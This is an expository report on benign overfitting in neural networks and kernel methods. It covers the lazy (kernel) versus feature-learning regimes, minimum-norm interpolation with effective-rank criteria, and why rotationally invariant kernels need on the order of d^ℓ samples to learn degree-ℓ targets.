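# Benign overfitting and sample-efficient feature learning in neural networks, compared with kernel methods

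## What do benign overfitting, the kernel regime and feature learning mean?

Benign overfitting occurs when a learning method reproduces every label in its training data, including the wrong ones, and still predicts new cases about as well as any method could. Feature learning occurs when training changes the quantities a neural network computes from its input, not only how it combines them. Researchers often study the two together because both relate to a theory that treats a very wide network as a *kernel method*, a predictor built from a measure of similarity between inputs that the user fixes before looking at any labels. This theory explains part of benign overfitting but little of feature learning.

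### Networks that fit random labels

Much of the current interest goes back to an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). The team took CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the label of every training picture with a class drawn at random. With unchanged settings, standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. The team had expected training to fail or at least slow down sharply, because the random labels have no connection to the pictures. The table gives their results for networks trained without the usual safeguards against overfitting.

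| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

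A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on ImageNet with a million random labels from 1,000 categories, even though nobody had tuned it to fit random labels.

Classical statistical learning theory ties the gap between training and test performance to *capacity*, roughly the range of labelings that a class of models can fit. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best-matching model in the class fits randomly drawn +1 and −1 labels, on average. A class that can fit any random labels scores about 1, the maximum, which makes the resulting bound on the gap trivial. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that this problem remains even if we count only the models that training can reach. If that class had low capacity, training on random labels would have left a high training error in the random-label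 experiment. Explicit penalties on complexity are also not the main reason for good test performance. Removing both weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the pictures lowered the Inception network's test accuracy on true labels only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

None of this contradicts the classical theorems. They guarantee a small gap for low-capacity classes whatever the data, but they don't rule out a high-capacity class doing well on particular data. Capacity alone cannot explain why the same network, trained with the same algorithm, predicts well after learning one set of labels and no better than chance after learning another. The explanation has to involve the data and the method's *inductive bias*, its preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well.

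Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks again fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the fraction corrupted, reaching 90%, the error rate of random guessing, only when every label was random. So a network can learn the pattern in the correct labels while memorising the corrupted ones.

### Noise, interpolation and three grades of overfitting

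To state that cost precisely, write each training example as an input x, a list of d numbers, with a label

y = f⋆(x) + ε.

Here f⋆ is the *target*, the function to learn, and ε is *label noise*, the part of the label that cannot be predicted from x. *Training error* is the average squared difference between prediction and label over the n training examples. *Test error* is the same average over fresh examples from the same source. For classification, the share of wrong answers replaces the squared difference. Even the target differs from fresh labels by ε, so no predictor can have a test error below the variance of the noise. This minimum is the *best achievable error*, or Bayes error, and a predictor's *excess error* is its test error minus this minimum. A method *interpolates* if it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones.

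Interpolating noisy labels forces training and test error apart. Suppose that in a two-class problem one label in ten is wrong at random. The best possible classifier then disagrees with 10% of fresh labels. An interpolating classifier has a training error of zero and a test error of at least 10%, so the gap is at least ten percentage points, with a thousand examples or a billion. Sterkenburg and colleagues use this argument to show that no bound on the gap can be informative here. It is no evidence of bad prediction, though. A classifier whose gap is exactly ten points is optimal. (They prefer the name "benign interpolation", since "overfitting" already implies bad prediction, but the older name is the common one.)

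Interpolating methods differ in how far their test error ends up above the best achievable error. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning procedures by the limit of their expected test error as n grows. Overfitting is *benign* if the limit is the best achievable error, *tempered* if it is worse but finite, and *catastrophic* if the error grows without bound. In classification with K classes, the catastrophic limit is 1 − 1/K, the error of guessing at random.

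Nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the label of the closest training input, is an example of the middle grade. Suppose two classes are cleanly separated and 10% of the training labels are flipped. Once n is large, the nearest neighbour of a new point almost always belongs to the right class, but its label is still flipped about 10% of the time, however much data is added. The error measured against the true classes therefore settles near 10%, while the best method would make no errors. A benign interpolator must confine the effect of each wrong label to a region so small that new points almost never land in it. Mallinar and colleagues give the example of a weighted average of the training labels, in which a training point's weight grows without limit as the input approaches it. The predictions follow the target except for a narrow spike at each noisy label. Their catastrophic example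 is a polynomial of high enough degree to pass through all n points, which swings wildly between them.

Some papers measure error against fresh noisy labels, where the best achievable error is the noise level, and others against clean labels, where it is zero. Papers also differ in how the input dimension d scales with n. Mallinar and colleagues keep d fixed as n grows, whereas many proofs of benign overfitting need d to be at least comparable to n, so the same method can be classified differently under the two limits.

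### The two-layer network and its linearisation

Most of the theory concerns the simplest network that can learn features, with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x).

Neuron i takes the inner product of the input x with its first-layer weights wᵢ, a vector of d numbers, and applies a nonlinear function σ, such as the ReLU, max(z, 0). The m values σ(wᵢ·x) are the features. The network's output is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its second-layer weight aᵢ. Training starts from random weights and changes them by gradient descent, in many small steps that each lower the training error. If the wᵢ kept their initial values, training would be linear regression on m random features.

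Now let the weights change by small amounts Δaᵢ and Δwᵢ from their starting values. To first order, the output changes by

(1/m) Σᵢ Δaᵢ σ(wᵢ·x) + (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ σ′(wᵢ·x) (Δwᵢ·x).

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, call the model in the first sum the random-features model and the model in the second the neural tangent model. Both sums are curved functions of x but linear in the changes Δaᵢ and Δwᵢ. Within this approximation, training the network is again a linear regression, and the random starting weights have settled its features before the first label comes in. The inner product of the feature vectors of two inputs x and x′ measures their similarity:

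K(x, x′) = (1/m²) Σᵢ [σ(wᵢ·x) σ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² σ′(wᵢ·x) σ′(wᵢ·x′) (x·x′)].

This is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*.

Whether the approximation holds until the end of training depends on how far the wᵢ have to move. Suppose the second-layer weights have typical size A and fitting the data requires the output to change by an amount of order one. If every wᵢ shifts by a distance δ in a helpful direction, the second sum changes by about Aδ, because the factor 1/m turns the sum into an average. So δ must be about 1/A. The first term that the expansion omits is quadratic in δ, about Aδ², so it is also about 1/A.

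With A of order one, the neurons have to turn through an appreciable angle and the neglected term is as large as the one kept. The features change, and the linear model is no guide to the result. This is the *feature-learning regime*, which theorists also call the mean-field regime because they describe the very wide network by the distribution of its neurons. With A of order √m, each wᵢ needs to shift by only about 1/√m, and the neglected term shrinks at the same rate as the network widens. No single neuron moves noticeably, but m small shifts add up to a large change in the output. This is the *kernel regime*, or lazy training. (The output need not start out large. With random signs on the aᵢ the contributions mostly cancel.)

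Many papers put the choice into the prefactor instead. With second-layer weights of order one, a factor 1/√m gives the kernel regime and 1/m the mean-field one, which is the form in *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (2025). Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, treat a general prefactor α(m). They compare how fast the loss falls with how fast the network's derivatives change, and for a randomly started network they bound the ratio that controls the departure from linearity by a multiple of

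1/√m + 1/(m α(m)).

The bound goes to zero whenever m α(m) grows without limit, but not when α(m) = 1/m. Whether a wide network is in the kernel regime therefore depends on the scale α(m), not on width alone. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019) reach a compatible result in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*. Multiplying the output by a factor α makes the kernel change at a rate proportional to 1/α, and in the limit of large α the kernel stays at its starting value over any fixed length of training.

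The choice affects prediction. Chizat and colleagues generated labels from a small network of three neurons with 100-dimensional inputs and trained wider networks on those labels. Under the 1/√m scaling, test error rose as the networks widened, while under 1/m it stayed close to zero. On CIFAR-10, a widened VGG-11 network (a standard image classifier) reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the kernel regime. This second comparison is less clean because the linearised network reached only 61.0% on its own training data, which the team attributed to a badly conditioned linear problem. Newer, small-scale evidence is consistent with these results. In *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), two networks jointly solve a nested regression problem on synthetic data, and test losses are lowest when both start with small weights.

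Real networks lie somewhere between the kernel regime and full feature learning. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, derives a single "richness" scale between these two extremes from the requirement that training a wide network be stable and make progress. At finite width, behaviour changes smoothly along this scale. More theorems have been proved about the kernel end because it is easier to analyse. According to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), no one has yet proved under realistic assumptions that mean-field networks of finite width reach the best fit.

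Features can also change without improving. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured how far the tangent kernel moved while a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The amount of movement did not distinguish training on true labels from training on shuffled ones. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, describe something similar in theory. They start the two-layer network above with second-layer weights of order √m and train it on about as many examples as it has weights. In the first phase of training, the first-layer weights move by about 1/√m, as in the calculation above, and test error falls. In the next phase, the weights move much further, but at right angles to the one direction that matters for the target. Training error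 keeps falling while test error stays the same.

### Kernel regression with and without a ridge

In the kernel regime the trained network has an explicit formula. A kernel k(x, x′) assigns a similarity to each pair of inputs and also defines a norm ‖f‖, which is larger for functions that are rougher by that kernel's standard. *Kernel ridge regression* picks the function that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²,

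where the ridge λ > 0 sets the price of roughness. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, give the solution as

f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + nλI)⁻¹ y.

Here K is the n × n table of similarities between training inputs, k(x) lists the similarities between the new input x and each training input, y lists the labels, and I is the identity matrix. As λ goes to zero, and provided K is invertible, this becomes

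f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y.

At a training input xᵢ, the list k(xᵢ) is row i of K, so the formula returns yᵢ exactly. The zero-ridge limit has the smallest norm of all functions that fit the data exactly, so it is called the *minimum-norm interpolator*. Gradient descent on a kernel model, started from zero, converges to the same function. Li and colleagues note that stopping at time t acts much like a ridge of size 1/t, which is why *early stopping*, ending training before the labels fit exactly, is a form of regularisation. Mei and colleagues obtain the same zero-ridge formula, with the tangent kernel in place of k, as the endpoint of training a two-layer network in the kernel limit.

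The formula is linear in the labels, and this allows an exact separation. Substituting y = f⋆ + ε at the training inputs gives

f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ f⋆(X) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ ε,

where f⋆(X) lists the target's values at the training inputs. The first term is the prediction the method would make from clean labels, the second the prediction it would make from pure noise. If the noise has mean zero and variance s², independently for each example, the cross terms average out and the expected excess error is the error on clean data plus s² times the average of ‖K⁻¹k(x)‖². That last factor depends on the inputs and the kernel but not on the target. Whether it is small comes down to how many weak directions of the data share the burden of absorbing the noise. No such separation holds for a network that learns features, because there the noisy labels help to shape the features themselves.

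### Targets that depend on a few directions

Kernel methods and feature-learning networks differ most on targets that ignore most of their input. A *single-index* target depends on x through one direction u:

f⋆(x) = φ(u·x).

An example is (u·x)². If u happens to be the first coordinate axis and d is 1,000, the target is x₁² and the other 999 coordinates are irrelevant, though the learner does not know that in advance. A *multi-index* target depends on x through a few directions, the columns of a matrix U:

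f⋆(x) = φ(Uᵀx).

The product x₁x₂ is an example with two, and no single direction is enough to compute it.

*Sample complexity* is the number of training examples a method needs to reach a given test error, expressed here mostly as a power of d. At d = 1,000, going from d to d² examples means going from a thousand to a million. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an extreme case in which the target is a single neuron, σ(u·x), and the inputs are spread evenly over all directions. A network with one hidden neuron learns it from about d log d examples, or roughly 7,000 at d = 1,000. The corresponding kernel method's test error stays above a positive constant if the number of examples grows only as any fixed power of d. A network can favour u by turning its first-layer weights towards it, but the tangent kernel of a fully connected network cannot, because it treats all directions alike.

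### Noise and signal

Benign overfitting concerns how noise in the labels affects a method's predictions, while sample efficiency concerns how many examples the method needs to learn the signal. Under the taxonomy, a benign method must eventually learn the target, since otherwise its test error would never reach the floor, but it may take any number of examples to do so. The spiky weighted average is benign without being sample-efficient. It fits wrong labels without lasting harm, but it predicts from nearby examples, and in high dimension it needs an enormous number of them before any are near. A learner can also be sample-efficient without overfitting benignly. Suppose it has found the direction u of a single-index target and gives each new input the label of the training example with the closest value of u·x. It needs few further examples because it has reduced a problem in 1,000 dimensions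 to a problem in one. But if 10% of its training labels are wrong, it will still repeat a wrong one about a tenth of the time.

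## How can a kernel method fit noise and still predict well?

A kernel method with zero ridge is linear regression on a long, fixed list of features. The explanation starts with linear regression because that is where theorists know most precisely when fitting noise is harmless. Kernels need a separate argument, but the mechanism is much the same.

### Minimum-norm linear regression

Suppose the target is linear, f⋆(x) = θ⋆·x, and the inputs have p coordinates, with p larger than the number of examples n. Infinitely many weight vectors θ then reproduce all n labels. Gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest of them,

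θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where the rows of X are the training inputs. This is the zero-ridge kernel formula with XXᵀ in place of K, so its expected excess error splits as before into a signal part and a noise part, with s² again the variance of the label noise:

θ⋆ᵀ(I − P)V(I − P)θ⋆ + s² tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹XVXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹].

Here V is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and P projects onto the n-dimensional span of the training inputs. The signal part comes from the component of θ⋆ outside that span, about which the data give no information. The noise part is the error caused by fitting ε.

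Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the noise part is small. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of V, which are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Set aside the k strongest directions and write T(k) = vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + … for the variance that remains. Two *effective ranks* count the remaining directions:

r(k) = T(k) / vₖ₊₁ and R(k) = T(k)² / (vₖ₊₁² + vₖ₊₂² + …).

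If q directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal q. If a few of them dominate, both are smaller, and r(k) is never larger than R(k). Now let k⋆ be the smallest k for which r(k) reaches bn, where b is a constant. The directions up to k⋆ count as strong and the rest as the tail. Up to constant factors, the noise part equals

s² (k⋆/n + n/R(k⋆)).

The term k⋆/n is the usual error from estimating k⋆ coefficients from n noisy examples, and ordinary least squares on the strong directions would have it too. The term n/R(k⋆) is the extra error from interpolating. The formula bounds the noise part from both above and below, so a long tail is necessary as well as sufficient. If k⋆ exceeds a certain fraction of n, interpolating adds an error of at least a fixed multiple of s².

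### Why many weak directions absorb noise

If a tail has q directions that all have variance v, the tail part of a training input has squared length about qv. The inner product of two different inputs' tail parts is only about v√q, because their coordinates are independent and the products mostly cancel. With q much larger than n, the tail parts of the training inputs are therefore almost orthogonal. The interpolator can fit the noise εᵢ in one label by adding εᵢ/(qv) times the tail part of xᵢ to θ̂. This corrects the prediction at xᵢ and barely changes it at the other training inputs. At a fresh input, the correction is about εᵢ/√q with a random sign, so the n corrections together contribute a variance of about s²n/q, which is the term n/R(k⋆).

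The tail also affects how the method estimates the strong directions. Its contribution to XXᵀ is close to qv times the identity, and ridge regression likewise adds a multiple of the identity to XXᵀ. The interpolator therefore treats the strong directions much as ridge regression would, even without an explicit ridge penalty. Bartlett and colleagues prove more generally that once r(k) is above bn, the n eigenvalues of the tail's contribution agree up to a constant factor.

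Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, call this *self-induced regularization* and calculate its size. For an interpolator, the effective ridge λ⋆ is the solution of

n = Σᵢ vᵢ/(vᵢ + λ⋆),

which is positive whenever p > n. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, the noise part is then close to s²D/(n − D), where D = Σᵢ vᵢ²/(vᵢ + λ⋆)².

Suppose we have n = 1,000 examples and ten strong directions of variance 1. The tail has a total variance of 10, spread evenly over either 2,000 or 100,000 directions. In both cases k⋆ = 10 if we set the unspecified constants to 1. The table gives the noise part as a multiple of s².

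| Tail directions | Variance of each | k⋆/n | n/R(k⋆) | Their sum | Formula with λ⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Fitting the noise roughly doubles the best achievable error with the short tail but adds 2% with the long tail, and half of that 2% would be there without interpolation. The two formulas differ by a factor of two for the short tail, which the constants in the bound allow. With the long tail, the signal is barely distorted because λ⋆ is 0.01, so each strong coefficient shrinks by about 1%. The resulting error is about a ten-thousandth of the signal's variance.

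Prediction also suffers if the tail's total variance is too large. Suppose the 100,000 directions had a total variance of 1,000 instead of 10. The noise part of the excess error would stay small, at about 0.013 s², but λ⋆ would rise to about 1. The strong coefficients would shrink by half, so the excess error would include a quarter of the signal's variance. The signal bound of Bartlett and colleagues is likewise small only if r(0), the total input variance divided by v₁, is small compared with n.

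Benign overfitting therefore needs a tail of very many directions with roughly similar variances and a small total variance. Few fixed spectra in infinite dimension qualify. If vₖ falls as a power k^(−α) with α > 1, Misiakiewicz and Montanari find that k⋆ and R(k⋆) both grow in proportion to n. The noise then adds a fixed multiple of s² to the error however large n is, which is called tempered overfitting. If vₖ falls as 1/(k logᵝk) with β > 1, overfitting is benign, but the noise part of the error shrinks only like 1/log n.

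Overfitting can be benign under a wider range of conditions in finite dimensions than in infinite dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues take a spectrum that decays exponentially and add the same small variance in each of p directions, as faint measurement noise in the inputs would. Overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than the sample size n and the total added variance is small compared with n, though not exponentially small. They regard this as the typical case.

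The built-in ridge can even make an explicit one unnecessary. Misiakiewicz and Montanari discuss a model in which the label depends on a few hidden variables and the p features are noisy linear mixtures of them. With 20 examples per hidden variable, test error peaks at p = n, where the built-in ridge is too weak. Tuning an explicit ridge removes the peak, but once p is much larger than n, the best explicit ridge is zero.

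The analysis so far concerns the Euclidean norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends it to a family of other norms and recovers the criteria above in the Euclidean case. For the norm that sums absolute values, its results can differ sharply between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs.

### The ridge inside a kernel matrix

Bartlett and colleagues avoid applying their theorem to wide networks. The tangent kernel's eigenvalues can have the required heavy tail, but the proof assumes the features are linear combinations of independent variables. Kernel features are all functions of the same d coordinates, so they are far from independent. The argument for kernels starts from the matrix K instead.

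Let the kernel depend on the inner product of its inputs, K(x, x′) = h(x·x′/d), and let every input have squared length d. The infinite-width tangent kernel of a fully connected network has this form. For two unrelated inputs, x·x′/d is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 at d = 1,000. Off the diagonal of K, the function h is therefore almost indistinguishable from its tangent line at zero. On the diagonal the argument is 1, and the curvature of h counts in full. Leaving out the constant h(0), which only shifts all entries equally, this gives

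K ≈ μ₁² XXᵀ/d + μ⋆² I,

with μ₁² = h′(0) and μ⋆² = h(1) − h(0) − h′(0). For h(t) = eᵗ, the coefficients are 1 and e − 2 ≈ 0.718. At d = 1,000 the tangent line misses a typical off-diagonal entry by about 0.0005.

In *Just Interpolate*, Liang and Rakhlin (2018) used this kind of approximation to study interpolation when n is comparable to d. According to Li and colleagues, they were the first to show theoretically that kernel interpolation can predict well in high dimension. In their analysis, the test error goes to zero when the inputs have low-dimensional structure, which has the same role as the few strong directions in the linear theory.

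The identity term explains why. Write the predictor as f̂(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where the coefficients α = K⁻¹y make it fit the labels. Substituting the approximation into Kα = y gives

μ₁² XXᵀα/d + μ⋆² α = y.

The first term gives the values of a linear function, g(x) = μ₁² Σᵢ αᵢ (xᵢ·x)/d, at the training inputs. Linear ridge regression with ridge μ⋆² would produce exactly this function, which misses each label yᵢ by μ⋆²αᵢ. The kernel predictor fits the label by adding a spike of exactly that size at xᵢ, because the similarity of xᵢ to itself exceeds the tangent line by μ⋆². At a new input, the similarities lie almost on the tangent line, so the spikes add almost nothing and the predictor is close to the smooth function g.

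These spikes are wide. For h(t) = eᵗ, a spike still has a fifth of its peak height at an input 60 degrees away. But in 1,000 dimensions, a new input is almost always within a few degrees of a right angle to every training input, where each spike has less than a thousandth of its peak height. At such an input, a thousand spikes with random signs add up to about 4% of the peak height of one. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) uses the same division, into a simple component that predicts and a spiky one that interpolates, to describe several methods that overfit benignly.

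### Between successive powers of the dimension

With more data, a kernel can learn curved functions in addition to linear ones, and the boundary between its smooth part and its spikes moves to higher-degree polynomials. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe the general pattern for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. If n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) for some whole number ℓ, then K is close to a low-rank matrix plus γI. The low-rank matrix comes from polynomials of degree up to ℓ, which act as the strong directions. There are only about d^ℓ of them, fewer than the number of examples. The higher-degree polynomials together supply the γI term. There are about d^(ℓ+1)/(ℓ+1)! polynomials of degree ℓ + 1 alone, and the kernel's symmetry gives them all the same eigenvalue, so they form a long flat tail.

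The theorem assumes that h has a component at every degree and that n lies between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0. For any ridge from zero up to a fixed constant, the excess error then equals the mean squared error of the best degree-ℓ polynomial approximation to f⋆, plus a vanishing remainder. No method based on an inner-product kernel can do better, so zero ridge is optimal among these methods. The label noise adds nothing to the excess error in the limit.

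The gap between n and each end of the range is essential. When n is close to d^ℓ/ℓ!, there are about as many polynomials of degree ℓ as examples, so these directions are too weak to estimate well and too few to spread the noise. Test error can then peak, much as the short tail in the table raises it.

The linear formula also predicts how fast the noise part vanishes. Putting d^ℓ for k⋆ and d^(ℓ+1) for R(k⋆) gives d^ℓ/n + n/d^(ℓ+1). At d = 1,000 and n ≈ 31,600, halfway between the first two powers on a logarithmic scale, each term is about 3%. *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions* (2024) establishes this rate rigorously. As Li and colleagues report it, the full excess error is, up to constants,

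d^ℓ/n + n/d^(ℓ+1) + d^(−(ℓ+1)s),

where s measures how smooth the target is by the kernel's own standard. For targets below a certain smoothness, interpolation converges as fast as any method could. For smoother ones it still converges but more slowly than the best rate, because the noise terms then dominate. This does not contradict the optimality theorem, which compares errors only up to a vanishing remainder. The rates compare the remainders themselves. For a target with no smoothness at all (s = 0), the error does not vanish.

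This explanation depends on the input dimension d growing with the sample size n. In fixed dimension, fresh inputs fall near training inputs, and interpolating noise with common kernels harms prediction.

### Networks trained in the kernel regime

The tangent kernel describes an infinitely wide network, but a wide enough finite network has nearly the same test error. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show this for the linearised two-layer network with m neurons, where training the first layer means fitting md parameters. If md exceeds n by a large enough power of log(md), the test error differs from that of the infinite-width kernel by order √(n/(md)), up to logarithms, even at zero ridge. For d = 1,000 and n ≈ 31,600, md reaches n at only 32 neurons, though the logarithmic factors mean that more are needed. If only the second layer is trained, the model has m parameters, and m itself has to be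 large compared with n.

These widths are for the linear model. Existing proofs require far greater widths to guarantee that a real network follows its linearisation closely enough. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2024), in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse the network itself, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere and any bounded target and noise. They state that for every ε > 0, if n, m and d are large enough, there is a stopping time at which training error and excess error are both below ε. Even in the easiest case, where the target lies almost entirely in the kernel's d leading directions, they need n to be at least a large multiple of d, md to be well above n, and m to be well above d⁵. At d = 1,000, this means well over 10¹⁵ neurons.

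Park and colleagues' claim about training error is hard to reconcile with the structure of the kernel matrix K. In the easy case, their stopping time is 8d log(2/ε). Gradient flow in the kernel regime reduces the error along each eigenvector of K at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue divided by n. When n is well above d, most of the noise lies along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are of order one rather than n/d. Fitting the noise should therefore take a time of order n log(1/ε), much longer than their stopping time. They prove the bound on excess error separately, so this objection does not affect it. But a network with low excess error that has not yet fitted its noise is an example of early stopping rather than benign overfitting.

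Guarantees are easier to obtain in classification, because a disturbance does no harm unless it changes the sign of the output. In *Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) study deep ReLU networks on two well-separated clusters of inputs with a fraction η of the labels flipped. After one pass of stochastic gradient descent, the test error against noisy labels is at most η plus a term that shrinks exponentially in n², as long as the step size is fixed and the network's output does not become too steep. They show separately that training can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero if the width is polynomial in n and the number of layers.

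Zhu and colleagues' key assumption is that two inputs from the same class are, on average, more similar under the tangent kernel than two from different classes. This usually held when they checked it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 1,000 images of each digit. Their result for regression is weaker, leaving an excess error of constant order that depends on the label noise and the random starting weights. They describe this as benign overfitting, but in this report's terms the bound guarantees tempered overfitting at best.

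### Signal that ends up in the spikes

The kernel predictor cannot distinguish label noise from signal that it has too few samples to learn. When n is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the spike at xᵢ fits both the noise εᵢ and the value at xᵢ of the target's components above degree ℓ. For example, suppose the target is (u·x)² − 1, the labels have no noise, and n is between d and d². The interpolator fits every label exactly but predicts close to zero at fresh inputs, because the target has no linear part and the spikes absorb all of it. The excess error is the target's entire variance. Adding label noise would not make the predictions worse, but the overfitting still would not be benign, because the error would stay far above the best achievable.

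More layers do not help in this setting, because the tangent kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the inner product at any depth, and the optimality theorem covers all such kernels. Li and colleagues doubt that kernel regression is the right model for the benign overfitting of neural networks, because kernel interpolation in high dimension at best matches a kernel method with a well-chosen ridge, and does worse for smooth targets. An inner-product kernel also needs on the order of a million examples to learn (u·x)² − 1 at d = 1,000, although the only unknown is the direction u.

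## How many samples does a kernel method need?

An inner-product kernel needs so many examples for (u·x)² − 1 because it has to learn all quadratic polynomials to learn one. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues proved the general version in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2020).

### The d^ℓ theorem

Let the inputs be spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d. A kernel is *rotationally invariant* if rotating both of its inputs in the same way leaves their similarity unchanged. On a sphere, such a kernel depends only on the inner product x·x′, so a kernel method trained on n examples predicts with

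f̂(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ h(x·xᵢ/d)

for some function h and coefficients αᵢ. The lower bound allows any coefficients at all, including the best ones that someone who already knew the target could pick. If n is at most d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, the test error is still at least the variance of the target's components above degree ℓ, up to a vanishing remainder. A different loss function, a better ridge or noiseless labels cannot help. With n between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), kernel interpolation attains this bound, as explained earlier, so it learns the target up to degree ℓ and nothing more. The theorem applies to each fixed target, not just to the worst one in some class.

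A kernel method's error falls in steps as the number of samples n grows. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) illustrates this with a single-index target whose variance is split equally between a quadratic term and a Hermite polynomial of higher degree p, which are uncorrelated under Gaussian inputs. The theory predicts that a kernel learns nothing below d² samples, and only the quadratic term between d² and d^p. In experiments with networks of 100 and 1,000 neurons, the random-features and tangent models fitted only the quadratic term. A gradient-based algorithm that trained the first-layer weights learned both terms, and in theory it needs only about d² samples.

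### Why one polynomial costs as much as all of them

For a target of a single degree k, a short counting argument gives the bound. Consider the degree-k polynomials on the sphere that are uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. They form a space of B(d, k) dimensions, which is close to d^k/k! when d is large. The degree-k part of f̂ is a combination of n functions, one for each training input, so it lies in a subspace of at most n dimensions. Neither the inputs nor the kernel has a preferred direction, so on average this subspace captures the same share of every degree-k target. That share is at most n/B(d, k). The expected test error is therefore at least

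1 − n/B(d, k)

times the target's variance, at any d and n.

Ghorbani and colleagues' proof also handles targets that mix degrees. They observe that h(x·xᵢ/d) has the form of a neuron with first-layer weights xᵢ, so a kernel predictor trained on n examples is a network of n neurons whose first layer is random and fixed. Their theorem on how many such neurons a target requires therefore also applies to the number of samples.

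The table applies the counting bound at d = 1,000.

| Degree | Example target | Independent polynomials of that degree | Fewest samples for an error of 10% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 1,000 | 900 |
| 2 | x₁x₂ | 500,499 | 450,000 |
| 3 | x₁x₂x₃ | 167 million | 150 million |
| 4 | x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 42 billion | 38 billion |

For the target x₁x₂, a rotationally invariant kernel captures on average at most 0.2% of the variance with 1,000 samples and at most 20% with 100,000. The table gives minimum figures. A million samples is a more realistic requirement, because kernel interpolation with nearly 500,000 samples is prone to the peak in test error described earlier.

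At d = 1,000, a target of the form (u·x)(v·x), where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, has only 1,997 free parameters. The kernel method still has to estimate all of the roughly half a million coefficients of a general quadratic.

### Why extra layers do not help

The tangent kernel of a fully connected network is rotationally invariant at any depth because the initial weights are Gaussian with no preferred direction. Rotating the input x changes the inner products wᵢ·x in the same way as rotating every first-layer weight vector wᵢ in the opposite direction, and the rotated weights are exactly as likely as the original ones. Later layers receive the input only through these inner products. The gradients with respect to the first-layer weights also contain x itself, but this contributes only a factor x·x′ to the kernel, which does not change when both inputs are rotated. The symmetry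 is exact in an infinitely wide network, where the kernel does not depend on the particular random draw. Adding layers changes the function h but not the exponent of d.

The theorem does not apply to convolutional networks, because each first-layer filter acts on a small patch of the image, and rotating the whole input mixes the patches.

The barrier depends more on the kernel's rotational symmetry than on the inputs lying on a sphere. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (Donhauser, Wu and Yang, 2021) proves a similar barrier for Gaussian inputs with unequal variances and for several other distributions. The result covers many common kernels, including ones based on the distance between inputs. It replaces d with the effective rank r(0), which is the total input variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction. With n = r(0)^1.5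 samples, it rules out consistent learning above degree 3 for inputs on a sphere and above degree 6 otherwise. This is a looser bound than the theorem for uniform inputs, which rules out everything above degree 1.

Donhauser and colleagues also explain why earlier theorems implied vanishing error in high dimension. Those theorems assumed that the target's kernel norm stays bounded as d grows, but for the exponential inner-product kernel, the norm of even the function x₁ grows without limit.

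*Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) extends the lower bound to Gaussian inputs for tangent kernels of networks whose activation is a power of its input. Gaussian inputs vary in length, but each feature of these networks scales with a fixed power of the length, so the variation doesn't help the kernel. Ghorbani and colleagues later showed that the bound weakens when the inputs vary mostly along the directions the target depends on.

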